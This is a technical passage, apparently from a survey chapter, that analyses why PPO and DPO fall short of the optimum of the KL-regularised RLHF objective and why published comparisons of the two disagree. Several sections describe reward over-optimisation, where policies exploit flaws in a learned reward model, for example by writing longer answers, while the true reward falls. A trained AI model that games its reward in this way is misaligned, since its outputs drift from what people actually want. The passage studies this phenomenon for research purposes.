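DPO runs also end short of the ideal solution, for partly different reasons. One is that limited data weaken the control β should provide. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time and the dataset has many labels for the pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.31 at a difference of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. A sufficiently flexible policy would then push the rejected response's probability towards zero at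 any β, as in Xu and colleagues' example.

A reward model's loss has the same weakness, but its training ends before PPO begins. Its scores are then fixed and finite, so β determines a definite optimum. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes DPO as stepping exactly to the solution that β sets. This is true of the ideal solution with unlimited data, but in a real run the distance from the reference model also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

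The stopping point therefore matters for DPO as well as for PPO. A DPO run starts at a loss of 0.69, because all implicit rewards are zero. A short run may miss most of the possible improvement, but a longer one is not always better. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight drop in dialogue quality late in training and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause. A comparison that reports only one checkpoint may show DPO before or after its best point.

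DPO can also make preferred responses less likely, because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. Suppose both have a probability of 0.010 under the reference model, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.008 and the rejected one to 0.002. At β=1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The policy has moved 0.010 of probability to other responses, whose quality the comparison does not measure. Gopalan and colleagues note that earlier studies traced such drops to individual gradient steps, and they give an example in which the drop also occurs at the exact minimum of the loss.

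However, a drop is sometimes correct. In the first three-response example, people usually prefer the second response to the first, but the second response's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29 at the optimum because the third response is better still. Lambert considers the practical effect of these drops poorly understood.

Lambert also describes the source of the responses as a leading suspected reason why offline methods do worse than online ones. Offline training data usually come from earlier versions of the model or from other models, so the comparisons may contain little information about the current policy's mistakes. Online DPO avoids this problem, but it needs a person or a model to judge the new responses, and it loses some of DPO's computational savings.

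## Tests in which the true reward is known

Researchers cannot compute how far a trained language model is from the closed-form optimum, but they can show experimentally that it falls short by at least a certain amount. To do this, they replace human judgement with a fixed scoring program, such as a sentiment classifier or a large reward model, which labels the training comparisons and later scores the finished policies. Its scores are the true reward by definition, even where a person would disagree with them, so these tests measure optimisation and are weak evidence of how good the text is.

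The KL divergence can also be measured by averaging the log-ratio over sampled responses. Ji and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 512 test prompts. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 10 and the samples are independent, the standard error is about 0.2.

### Comparing policies at equal KL divergence

Each checkpoint of a training run can be plotted by its true reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. Runs with different KL penalties give points at different divergences, and the upper edge of a method's points is its reward-KL frontier.

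Suppose policies A and B are equally far from the reference model and A earns more reward. The penalty is then the same for both, whatever β is, and cancels from the difference:

$$J(A) - J(B) = \mathbb{E}_A[r] - \mathbb{E}_B[r]$$

No policy can beat the optimum, so B's optimisation gap is at least as large as this difference. In the earlier example with three responses, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The optimum for β=1 has an expected reward of 1.35 at a KL divergence of 0.32. A policy with probabilities of 0.32, 0.12 and 0.56 has the same KL divergence but an expected reward of only 1.24, so its gap at β=1 is 0.11. Part of its divergence comes from making the second response rarer than it should be.

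### The DPO sentiment experiment

Rafailov and colleagues used this design in 2023 to compare DPO with PPO. The task was to continue a film review so that it was positive. The prompts were the first two to eight tokens of IMDb reviews, the policy was GPT-2 large, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward.

After supervised fine-tuning on the reviews, the model wrote four completions for each of 25,000 prompts. The classifier's scores turned each set of four into six pairs, or 150,000 pairs in all. DPO trained directly on these pairs. PPO ran in three versions:

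| Version | Reward during training | Code and settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | reward model trained on the pairs | own version: normalised rewards, further tuning, 1,024 samples per step |
| PPO-GT | the classifier itself | the same own version |
| PPO-GT | the classifier itself | the public TRL library with its own settings |

The PPO runs used target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Two simpler methods brought the total to 22 runs. Rafailov and colleagues measured reward and KL divergence every 100 training steps until convergence. DPO earned a higher reward than every other method, including both versions of PPO-GT, at every KL divergence.

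An inaccurate reward model could explain the lower frontier for ordinary PPO, but not for PPO-GT, which trained on the same reward that the graph shows. Normalising that reward doesn't affect this argument, because rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing β, and the comparison holds for any β. PPO-GT therefore did not reach the best policy for its objective.

A lack of capacity cannot explain the shortfall either. DPO trained the same network from the same starting point, so PPO could have reached the same policy. DPO also had less information, because the pairs recorded only which completion scored higher, while PPO-GT received the scores themselves. PPO was not short of samples, since DPO's dataset contained 100,000 completions, which PPO would generate in 98 steps at 1,024 per step.

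The experiment does not show why PPO fell short. The cause could be noise in the gradient, bias from the critic, the learning rate, a mistake in the code or the way a target KL changes β during training. A mistake in just one implementation is less likely to be the explanation because two fell short, but they differed in several ways at once. The missing normaliser gave Rafailov and colleagues a theoretical reason to suspect high variance. Their frontier is consistent with high variance, but it would look the same if the learning rate were wrong.

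Each setting also probably had only one seed, since three versions of PPO at four targets, plus four settings each for DPO and one of the simpler methods, would already account for 20 of the 22 runs. The data suited DPO, because the pairs came from the reference model's own completions, unlike those in many offline datasets.

### EXO's version of the experiment

Ji and colleagues repeated the sentiment task in 2024 to test EXO, their method for minimising the reverse KL to the optimal policy. They trained their own classifier on the IMDb reviews and used its log-odds of positive sentiment as the true reward, which they call the oracle reward. They again used GPT-2 large as the policy.

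In the runs that learned directly from preference pairs, EXO achieved considerably more oracle reward than DPO at equal KL divergence. The DPO policy in this experiment was therefore also worse than the best attainable policy, and DPO's lead over PPO in 2023 is not evidence that DPO had reached the optimum.

The other group, PPO, EXO and the generalised DPO loss that compares $K$ responses at once, used a reward model trained on the pairs. EXO again had the highest frontier. Going from pairs to four responses with reward-model scores improved DPO's frontier, but going from four to eight made it worse. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the forward KL, which the generalised loss approaches as $K$ grows. If they are right, DPO did worse on this measure because it followed its own target more closely. They kept the other settings the same, so settings unsuited to eight responses may also explain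 the decline.

PPO received the most tuning. Ji and colleagues tried 15 combinations of learning rates, batch size, training length and number of initial critic-only steps, and reported the best. EXO and DPO shared one set of training settings. The KL penalties also differed, with a β of 0.1 for PPO and an effective β of 0.01 for the reward-model version of EXO (the product of its two settings). Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence largely corrects for this difference, but only over the range of divergences that both methods reach.

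Unlike PPO-GT, this PPO maximised the learned reward, and the oracle only scored its outputs. PPO could have achieved a higher learned reward than EXO at the same KL divergence and still received a lower oracle reward. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence of poor optimisation than the PPO-GT result. A graph of the learned reward against KL divergence would test the optimiser more directly.

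### A small problem with the opposite result

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the best response to each prompt was the one with the same number. PPO learned the optimal policy, while DPO gave too much probability to some responses outside the training data. The policy has only 64 probabilities, so they could read all of them directly instead of estimating them.

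Compared with the sentiment task, this task has far less sampling noise, which helps PPO, and its comparisons cover only some of the pairs for each prompt, which hurts DPO. Because both differences are present, the result does not show which matters more.

The ranking also changed within Shi and colleagues' 2025 experiments, depending on whether they restricted the policy or the reward model.

### When a higher learned reward means a lower true reward

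Outside these tests, PPO has only a learned reward to maximise, and maximising it well can do harm. The standard measurements of this harm come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and called it the gold reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each.

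The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. This is reward over-optimisation. For PPO, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy, and the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, chosen here for illustration, the curve looks like this:

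| KL divergence | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold reward | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 |

Policies at distances of 5 and 50 earn almost the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so if that pattern holds, the policy at 50 would have about three times the proxy reward of the policy at 5.

Simple noise in the proxy cannot produce such a fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy. The proxy's errors must therefore have been of another kind. For example, a proxy might overrate a style of answer that is rare in its training data, and the policy would then learn to produce that style more often.

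### How over-optimisation can reverse a ranking

Suppose two optimisers maximise the same learned reward for the same number of steps. The weaker one moves slowly and ends at a KL divergence of 20, while the stronger one ends at 100. On the illustrative curve, the weaker optimiser's final policy scores one point higher in gold reward. Judges who compared only the final policies would also prefer its answers, and a reader could conclude that it was the better alignment method, when its only advantage is that it ended at a lower KL divergence.

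Saving checkpoints reveals this, because the stronger optimiser passed a distance of 20 on its way to 100. If it scored 1.79 or more at that distance, the weaker optimiser has no advantage at equal distance, and the stronger one needed to stop earlier. Win rates at the end of training cannot show whether this is the case.

A better frontier for the learned reward need not mean a better one for the true reward. Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty, then tested several penalty strengths. With the penalty, PPO reached a higher learned reward at a given KL divergence, but the true reward did not measurably improve. The penalty acted much like early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to PPO's settings, which they mostly left at their defaults.

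"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cautions against using KL divergence to compare how much two different methods have optimised. Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's parameters and stays close to the initial policy. Its KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is only 10 for N of 60,000. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence for the same gain, and gold reward both rose and fell at larger KL divergences than with best-of-N. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without any optimisation.

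This means that two policies at the same KL divergence may have exploited a learned reward to very different degrees. It does not undermine the PPO-GT argument, which relies only on the objective penalising KL divergence. In the same experiments, best-of-N gained gold reward faster at low KL divergence but PPO reached a higher peak, so a comparison at a single KL divergence could have favoured either method.

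### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO never trains a separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the formula for PPO to DPO-type methods. These methods have no proxy score to track, and the experiments had no gold reward model, so win rates against the responses in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4, stood in for the true reward. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

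Length is a plausible cause of over-optimisation, since preference data often favour longer answers and a policy can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the frontier but did not remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

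Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight drop in dialogue quality late in DPO training, which fits this pattern. GPT-4 win rates are less direct evidence than Gao and colleagues' gold-model scores, because the gold model labelled the training data, whereas GPT-4 did not and has its own preferences.

### How much the preference data can support

Razin and colleagues (2025) also observed over-optimisation in their tests, where the true reward sometimes fell late in training. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how far a policy can move from the reference model with a given amount of preference data.

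They prove a bound for a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses suitable as answers. With $M$ comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of $K$, the gain in true reward over the reference model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

One term arises because a policy that stays within $K$ of one that ignores rewards can raise a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the rewards of all these responses could only pick the best, and the best of $n$ independent normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean.

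With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the second term is 6.4 and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Allowing a KL divergence above 6.4 does not raise this limit, and ten times the data raises it only to 4.2σ. The bound levels off and does not fall because it describes the best possible use of the data, but a policy that keeps maximising a flawed reward model can do worse.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of the predicted shape explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in gold reward. It fitted with and without label noise, and fitted better than linear or square-root growth with the amount of data.

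They optimised against the proxies with best-of-N sampling and with policy tilting, which shifts probability towards responses with high proxy rewards. Neither method is PPO or DPO, so the curves don't show which of those is the better optimiser. They do suggest that the size of the preference dataset affects what a comparison can detect. Once an optimiser has used most of the useful information in the preference data, a better one can keep raising the learned reward with almost no effect on the true reward. Two quite different optimisers would then score about equally on a test that measures only the true reward.

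## Experiments that change one part of PPO

In the DPO sentiment experiment, PPO fell short of the best attainable policy even when it trained on the true reward. Noise in the gradient, bias from the critic and unsuitable settings could each have caused this. Experiments that change only one component of PPO help tell these causes apart. On short dialogue responses, the critic's bias seems to do more harm than the noise. On programming problems, larger batches improved the results, which suggests that noise matters more there.

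### Raising λ

In GAE, lowering λ reduces the variance of the advantage estimates but increases the bias from the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the helpful-and-harmless dataset with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose with λ and was highest at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline and adds no bias. If variance were the main obstacle, a lower value should have worked best.

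The test compares the harm from variance with the harm from bias, so it does not show how large either one is. With a perfect critic, even λ=0 would reduce variance without adding bias. The ranking may therefore reflect the critic's inaccuracy more than the effect of low gradient variance. The batches were also large, with 2,048 responses each in the Llama runs. Averaging over 2,048 samples instead of 64 makes the standard error 5.7 times smaller.

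The length of the responses also suggests a problem with the critic. In the main Llama runs on this dataset, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for a version with λ = 1 and no clipping. If a critic predicts too little reward for unfinished responses, a low λ trains the policy to stop early, as in the earlier example of a critic whose predictions were all one point too low. The reward model did not favour such short responses, since the version with longer responses earned more reward.

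Ahmadian and colleagues also replaced the critic with the average of all rewards so far in training, and treated each response as a single action. This version earned more reward than the one with a critic and λ = 1. A good critic should reduce variance more than a running average, which ignores differences between prompts. Either the extra variance from using the average did little harm, or the critic was not removing much variance.

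### Removing clipping

In the same experiments, turning off clipping did not reduce the reward, and neither did removing the probability ratio as well, with λ at 1. If anything, these changes raised it slightly. This fits the finding that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

Clipping was rare partly because the runs took only two gradient steps per batch, at a low learning rate. On the first step every probability ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped. A run that takes many steps per batch could depend on clipping much more.

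Zheng and colleagues also found that the clipping range made little difference when they trained a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model. They then took the reuse of old data to an extreme by keeping the old policy in the ratio fixed at the reference model. Training fluctuated in its later stages, which was less damage than they had expected. Adding a KL penalty to this setup made training steadier but lowered final performance.

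### Does a concentrated policy have low variance?

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute their results to the fact that RLHF starts from a capable language model, whereas older studies that found high variance often trained policies from random or weak starting points. In their supervised Llama model, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each position after the first, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary had more than 90%. They argue that large and erratic updates are improbable with so few likely choices.

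The logit approximation from earlier gives a rough idea of how much concentration helps. Averaged over the tokens the policy might draw, a token's squared score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - 2\pi(y_t) + \textstyle\sum_v \pi(v)^2\big] = 1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

For a policy that chooses uniformly among 32,000 tokens, this is almost 1. If one token has a probability of 0.6, it is between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. This much concentration therefore reduces a token's contribution by about a third to a half, which is useful but well short of an order of magnitude.

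Concentration also shrinks the true gradient. In the earlier two-response examples, with the expected reward as the baseline, an accurate gradient estimate took about 710 samples when the policy gave one response a probability of 0.9, but only one sample when it chose evenly. A concentrated policy may therefore be safe from destructive updates and still learn slowly, because the noise in its gradient estimates is large relative to the true gradient.

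Ahmadian and colleagues also tested the effect of noise more directly, by adding random noise to the rewards while training with RLOO, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. This noise raises only the gradient's variance. The policies reached lower rewards, measured without the added noise, so variance did reduce performance in their own setup.

RLOO lost a modest amount of reward given how much noise was added. In the Llama dialogue runs, the rewards of RLOO's responses had a standard deviation of about 1.7, and the strongest noise was nearly three times as large. RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of several responses, lost far more reward at the two higher noise levels, because noise often changes which response scores highest.

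### Larger batches on programming problems

Xu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reducing noise. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems with three levels of difficulty. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all of a problem's tests and 0 otherwise. They also used CodeContest, a harder set of problems, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on helpful-and-harmless dialogue.

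The experiments started from a basic PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another, so each row of the table includes the changes above it. The APPS columns give pass@5, the share of problems that at least one of five programs solves. The CodeContest column gives the same measure with 1,000 programs per problem. The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model not used in training.

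| Version | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before PPO | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% | 0.718 |

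Basic PPO more than halved the share of introductory problems that the model solved. Adding advantage normalisation brought the share back to roughly its level before PPO. Subtracting the batch mean reduces variance by correcting for a critic whose predictions are too high or too low on average. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the updates, which may have been badly wrong for rewards of 0 and 10. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

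The gain from larger batches is better evidence that noise was part of the problem, because a larger batch reduces the variance of the average gradient but does not correct a biased estimate. Xu and colleagues used a default batch size of 512, eight times that of the basic version, which cuts the standard error of the average gradient by a factor of 2.8. In a separate test with a 13-billion-parameter model, performance rose with batch size at all three difficulty levels of APPS.

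Larger batches may also make the critic more accurate. But Xu and colleagues fixed λ at 1, where a better critic helps only by reducing gradient variance, so any benefit from a more accurate critic would also come from reduced noise.

A more serious complication is that the number of updates may have changed with batch size. Their settings for the coding tasks list 16 passes over the training problems. If every version made the same number of passes, batches of 512 gave one eighth as many updates as batches of 64. The policy may have done better with large batches partly because it went through fewer harmful updates. A run with small batches and a lower learning rate would help to separate this effect from that of noise.

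The results also don't include the spread across seeds, and the CodeContest figures probably come from few problems. The percentages fit a set of 117 problems, so the gain in the table, from 15.4% to 19.6%, would be five problems. When the model could submit only 10 programs per problem, larger batches lowered the share solved from 6.8% to 5.1%, which would be a difference of two problems.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of change, in which the reference model slowly follows the policy as an exponential moving average of its parameters. Xu and colleagues explain that a fixed reference model can hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. Moving the reference model loosens the KL penalty, so the gain may come from changing the objective rather than from optimising the original one better.

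### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies' results agree where their tasks overlap. On dialogue, larger batches left Xu and colleagues' score unchanged at 0.716, and all three changes together raised it by only 0.012. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 had a much larger effect, lowering the score from 0.718 to 0.629. Both studies also support setting λ to 1. It was the best value in Ahmadian and colleagues' test, and the coding runs with λ at 1 benefited from larger batches. Larger batches reduce variance without relying on the critic, so they work well with λ at 1.

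Noise matters more in programming than in dialogue. In dialogue, a reward model gives almost every response a different score, so every batch contains some information about which responses are better. In programming, a test suite gives most failed programs the same reward. If 1% of sampled programs pass, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no passing program, and a batch of 512 has a 0.6% chance. In a batch without a passing program, the advantages differ only because of the KL penalty and the critic's predictions. Normalisation magnifies these differences, and PPO updates the policy on them as if they were informative.

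The APPS results fit this account. Larger batches raised the pass rate by a relative 11% on introductory problems, 28% on interview problems and 63% on competition problems, where success is rarest. In percentage points, though, the gain was slightly smaller on the harder problems.

Programs are also longer than dialogue responses. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens for code and 256 for dialogue, and responses from the policy gradient methods in Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama dialogue runs averaged 17 to 61 tokens. Longer responses tend to have noisier gradients, though the many predictable tokens in code may reduce the difference.

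Ahmadian and colleagues used batches of 512 or 2,048 responses in all their experiments, so they did not test the small batches at which Xu and colleagues saw PPO damage the model. Their conclusion that variance is a minor concern comes from experiments with short responses, a reward model and large batches, and it may not hold if any of these changes.

### How accurate is the critic?

The λ test suggests that the critic is inaccurate, and two studies of reasoning tasks examined this more closely. *VinePPO* (2024) found that critics trained on maths problems often made imprecise predictions and failed to distinguish promising steps in a solution from unproductive ones.

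*VinePPO* replaces the critic with more sampling. Text generation can restart from any point in a response, so the policy can write several continuations of a partial solution. Their mean reward is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward from that point. Subtracting the estimate before a step from the estimate after it gives an estimate of the step's advantage.

In the earlier example of a token that raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6, the advantage estimate at λ=1 had a standard deviation of 0.49. Using eight continuations before the token and eight after it reduces the standard deviation to 0.25, but requires extra sampling at every step.

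On several maths tasks, *VinePPO* consistently beat both PPO and methods that give every token in a response the same credit. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude from the success of methods without a critic that judging partial responses is unnecessary. According to *VinePPO*, these methods may match PPO because PPO's critic is too poor to be useful, and accurate judgements of partial solutions do help. Each conclusion could hold for the tasks it was based on, since a short dialogue answer has fewer separate steps that could go wrong than a maths solution.

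An inaccurate critic may be enough to make PPO training fail on long reasoning tasks. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) studied tasks in which the model writes a long chain of thought before answering. PPO with common RLHF settings failed on these tasks, as responses first became much shorter and performance on the AIME maths competition fell. The paper links the failure to bias in the critic from its initialisation and from how it learns during training.

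The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses. Huang and colleagues' example showed that a reward model's output can be far lower early in a response than at its end. A critic that starts this way greatly underrates unfinished text. At a low λ, this makes ending the response look like an improvement, which would explain why length collapses first.

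Longer responses make the problem worse. At λ=0.95, when 1,000 tokens follow a given token, the final reward's weight in that token's advantage is only about $5\times10^{-23}$. In practice, the reward then influences early tokens only through the critic, which needs time to learn.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* treats the shorter responses as the root cause of the lower accuracy, because length and performance are strongly correlated on complex reasoning tasks. This correlation is weak evidence for that claim, since biased updates could also have damaged the reasoning directly.

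The choice of initial critic made less difference in dialogue. Zheng and colleagues initialised one critic from the reward model and another from the supervised model, and the two runs converged to similar results. Training the critic before the first policy update made PPO more stable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that early fluctuations occur because the critic is still learning and the policy has no consistent direction.

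Zheng and colleagues also compared the value and advantage estimates produced by different settings of λ. At λ=0 the estimates had less variance but were numerically less stable in training, and at λ=1 they had more variance. They used 0.9 in their other experiments, following earlier PPO implementations. At λ=0.9, the final reward of a 50-token response has a weight of only 0.6% in the first token's advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues' results suggest that a higher λ might have worked better.

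### Measuring the variance during training

All of this evidence is indirect, because it infers the noise from how well a run performs. Li and colleagues estimated the gradient's variance while training models on maths problems without a critic. For a batch of $N$ responses, their estimate of the variance of the average gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat W_i A_i^2 \;-\; \Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat g_i\Big\|^2\right)$$

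Here $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, $\hat g_i$ is its gradient estimate, and $\hat W_i$ approximates the squared size of its score using the logits. The left-hand term measures how large the individual gradients are, and the right-hand term measures how large their average is. The variance is small when all the gradients point in the same direction, because the two terms nearly cancel, and grows when they point in different directions, because the average shrinks.

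The approximation avoids computing a separate gradient for each response. It assumes that the size of the full gradient is proportional to the size of the gradient at the logits. Because the constant of proportionality is unknown, the estimate is more useful for tracking changes within a run than as an absolute measurement.

In the collapses described earlier, variance was high when the gradient surged, and Li and colleagues conclude that the variance triggers the surge. The curves alone cannot establish this, because a policy that is already deteriorating may choose less likely tokens, which have larger scores and so increase the variance.

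Their experiments with different baselines are stronger evidence. Changing the baseline mainly affects the gradient's variance and adds little bias, so these experiments come fairly close to isolating the effect of variance. The methods in the table below all weight the group's rewards to form a baseline, but differ in how they calculate the weights and in whether the baseline varies by token position.

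| Weights based on | One baseline per response | A baseline for each token position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response length | early collapse | early collapse |
| Squared scores, from the logits | later collapse | stable |

The token-level baseline with logit-based weights also remained stable when Li and colleagues doubled the maximum response length to 16,000 tokens.

Stability affected peak performance more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. With logit-based weights, the response-level baseline peaked at 33.1% on AIME 2024 and the token-level baseline at 37.3%. On AIME 2025, their peaks were almost the same, at 30.1% and 30.3%. Comparing peak scores can therefore hide most of the difference in stability.

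These experiments show that variance can determine whether training on long maths solutions succeeds. They do not show how noisy the gradient is when PPO uses a critic and trains on a reward model's scores for short answers.

### Implementation details

Some of PPO's performance comes from implementation details that are not in its equations. Zheng and colleagues cite *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and others, 2020), which found that much of PPO's improvement in reward may come from small changes in the code. Huang and colleagues needed more than 20 such details to reproduce one set of RLHF summarisation results.

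Zheng and colleagues tested many of these details on their dialogue model:

| Detail | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | no clear benefit |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | more stable for a limited time |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | similar to rewards, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty at each token | stable over long training |
| Bonus for varied outputs (entropy bonus) | can stabilise training, but a 10% change in one threshold made it fail |
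| Limiting the size of the whole gradient | little difference |
| Starting from a model without supervised fine-tuning | failure |

Some of these changes to the advantages and to the critic's loss worked against each other when combined, so the paper recommends against mixing them freely. Its final version of PPO, called PPO-max, trained stably for 10,000 steps.

However, the instability they describe is over-optimisation of the reward model rather than a noisy gradient. In the failed runs described earlier, the policy settled into patterns that the reward model overrated, and its responses became longer and more predictable. The KL penalty prevents this by limiting how far the policy moves, which doesn't necessarily make the gradient more accurate. The penalty's success in these experiments therefore provides evidence about over-optimisation but little about variance.

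The effect of an implementation detail can also change from one task to another, so settings that work well on one task are an unreliable guide to another. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation helped in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments but not in Zheng and colleagues'. Advantage normalisation raised Xu and colleagues' introductory APPS result by 20 points, but it brought no significant improvement in a study of games that Zheng and colleagues cite.

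The name "PPO" therefore does not fully identify the method in a comparison. From the same starting model and with the same test-based reward, the share of introductory problems solved fell by 20.6 points with Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO and rose by 5.8 points with all three changes.

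## Direct comparisons of PPO with DPO and REINFORCE

Two studies from 2024 trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data and ranked PPO and DPO in opposite orders. Ahmadian and colleagues found DPO far better than PPO, and RLOO slightly better than DPO, while Xu and colleagues found PPO better than DPO. Their PPO training set-ups were quite different, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

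### The two rankings

Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge responses to 1,000 test prompts. It compared each dialogue response with the one people had preferred in the dataset, and each summary of a Reddit post with a reference summary. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
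| Policy gradient with critic, λ=1, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| RAFT, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

DPO beat PPO by 29.9 points in the Llama dialogue runs, but PPO led by a point on summaries. Setting λ to 1 and dropping clipping and the probability ratio raised PPO's Llama dialogue result from 32.0% to 52.3%. This closed two thirds of the gap to DPO, so most of DPO's lead was specific to the original PPO configuration.

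RLOO beat DPO by only 2.2 points in the Llama runs. This is weak evidence that RLOO is better, because in the Pythia dialogue runs it did 3.9 points better with two samples than with four, even though fewer samples make its baseline noisier. REINFORCE with a running average is a fairer comparison with PPO than RLOO is, because it needs only one response per prompt. It still beat PPO by 23.3 points on Llama dialogue.

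Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to 100 prompts. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. In their iterated DPO, the model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and the model trains on them with DPO again.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO against DPO | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO against iterated DPO | 36 | 36 | 28 |
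| PPO against the dataset's preferred response | 57 | 21 | 22 |
| DPO against the dataset's preferred response | 55 | 21 | 24 |

If the PPO and DPO models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would still occur about one time in five. Other evidence also favours PPO, though. Human judges preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29%, and a reward model not used in training gave PPO an average score of 0.718 and DPO 0.611. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 60% of the PPO–DPO comparisons, compared with about 35% expected by chance given each one's totals.

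### Why the dialogue results disagree

The studies differ in almost every setting that could affect the ranking:

| | Ahmadian and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B |
| Reward model | their own, from the supervised model | their own |
| Responses per PPO batch | 2,048 | 512 |
| Updates per batch | 2 | 4 |
| PPO learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
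| Passes over the prompts | 2 | 5 |
| Reference model in PPO | fixed | slowly follows the policy |
| Judge | GPT-4, 1,000 prompts | GPT-4, 100 prompts, and people |
| Main comparison text | dataset's preferred response | the other model's response |
| PPO checkpoint | highest reward on test prompts | highest reward on validation prompts |

Both studies report one similar measure, how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the dataset's preferred response. DPO won 61.9% of the time in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments and 55% in Xu and colleagues', where another 21% were ties. These results are quite close, depending on how one counts the ties. PPO won 32.0% of the time in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments and 57% in Xu and colleagues', again with 21% tied, so PPO and DPO were almost equal in the latter. The disagreement between the studies therefore comes mainly from PPO's results.

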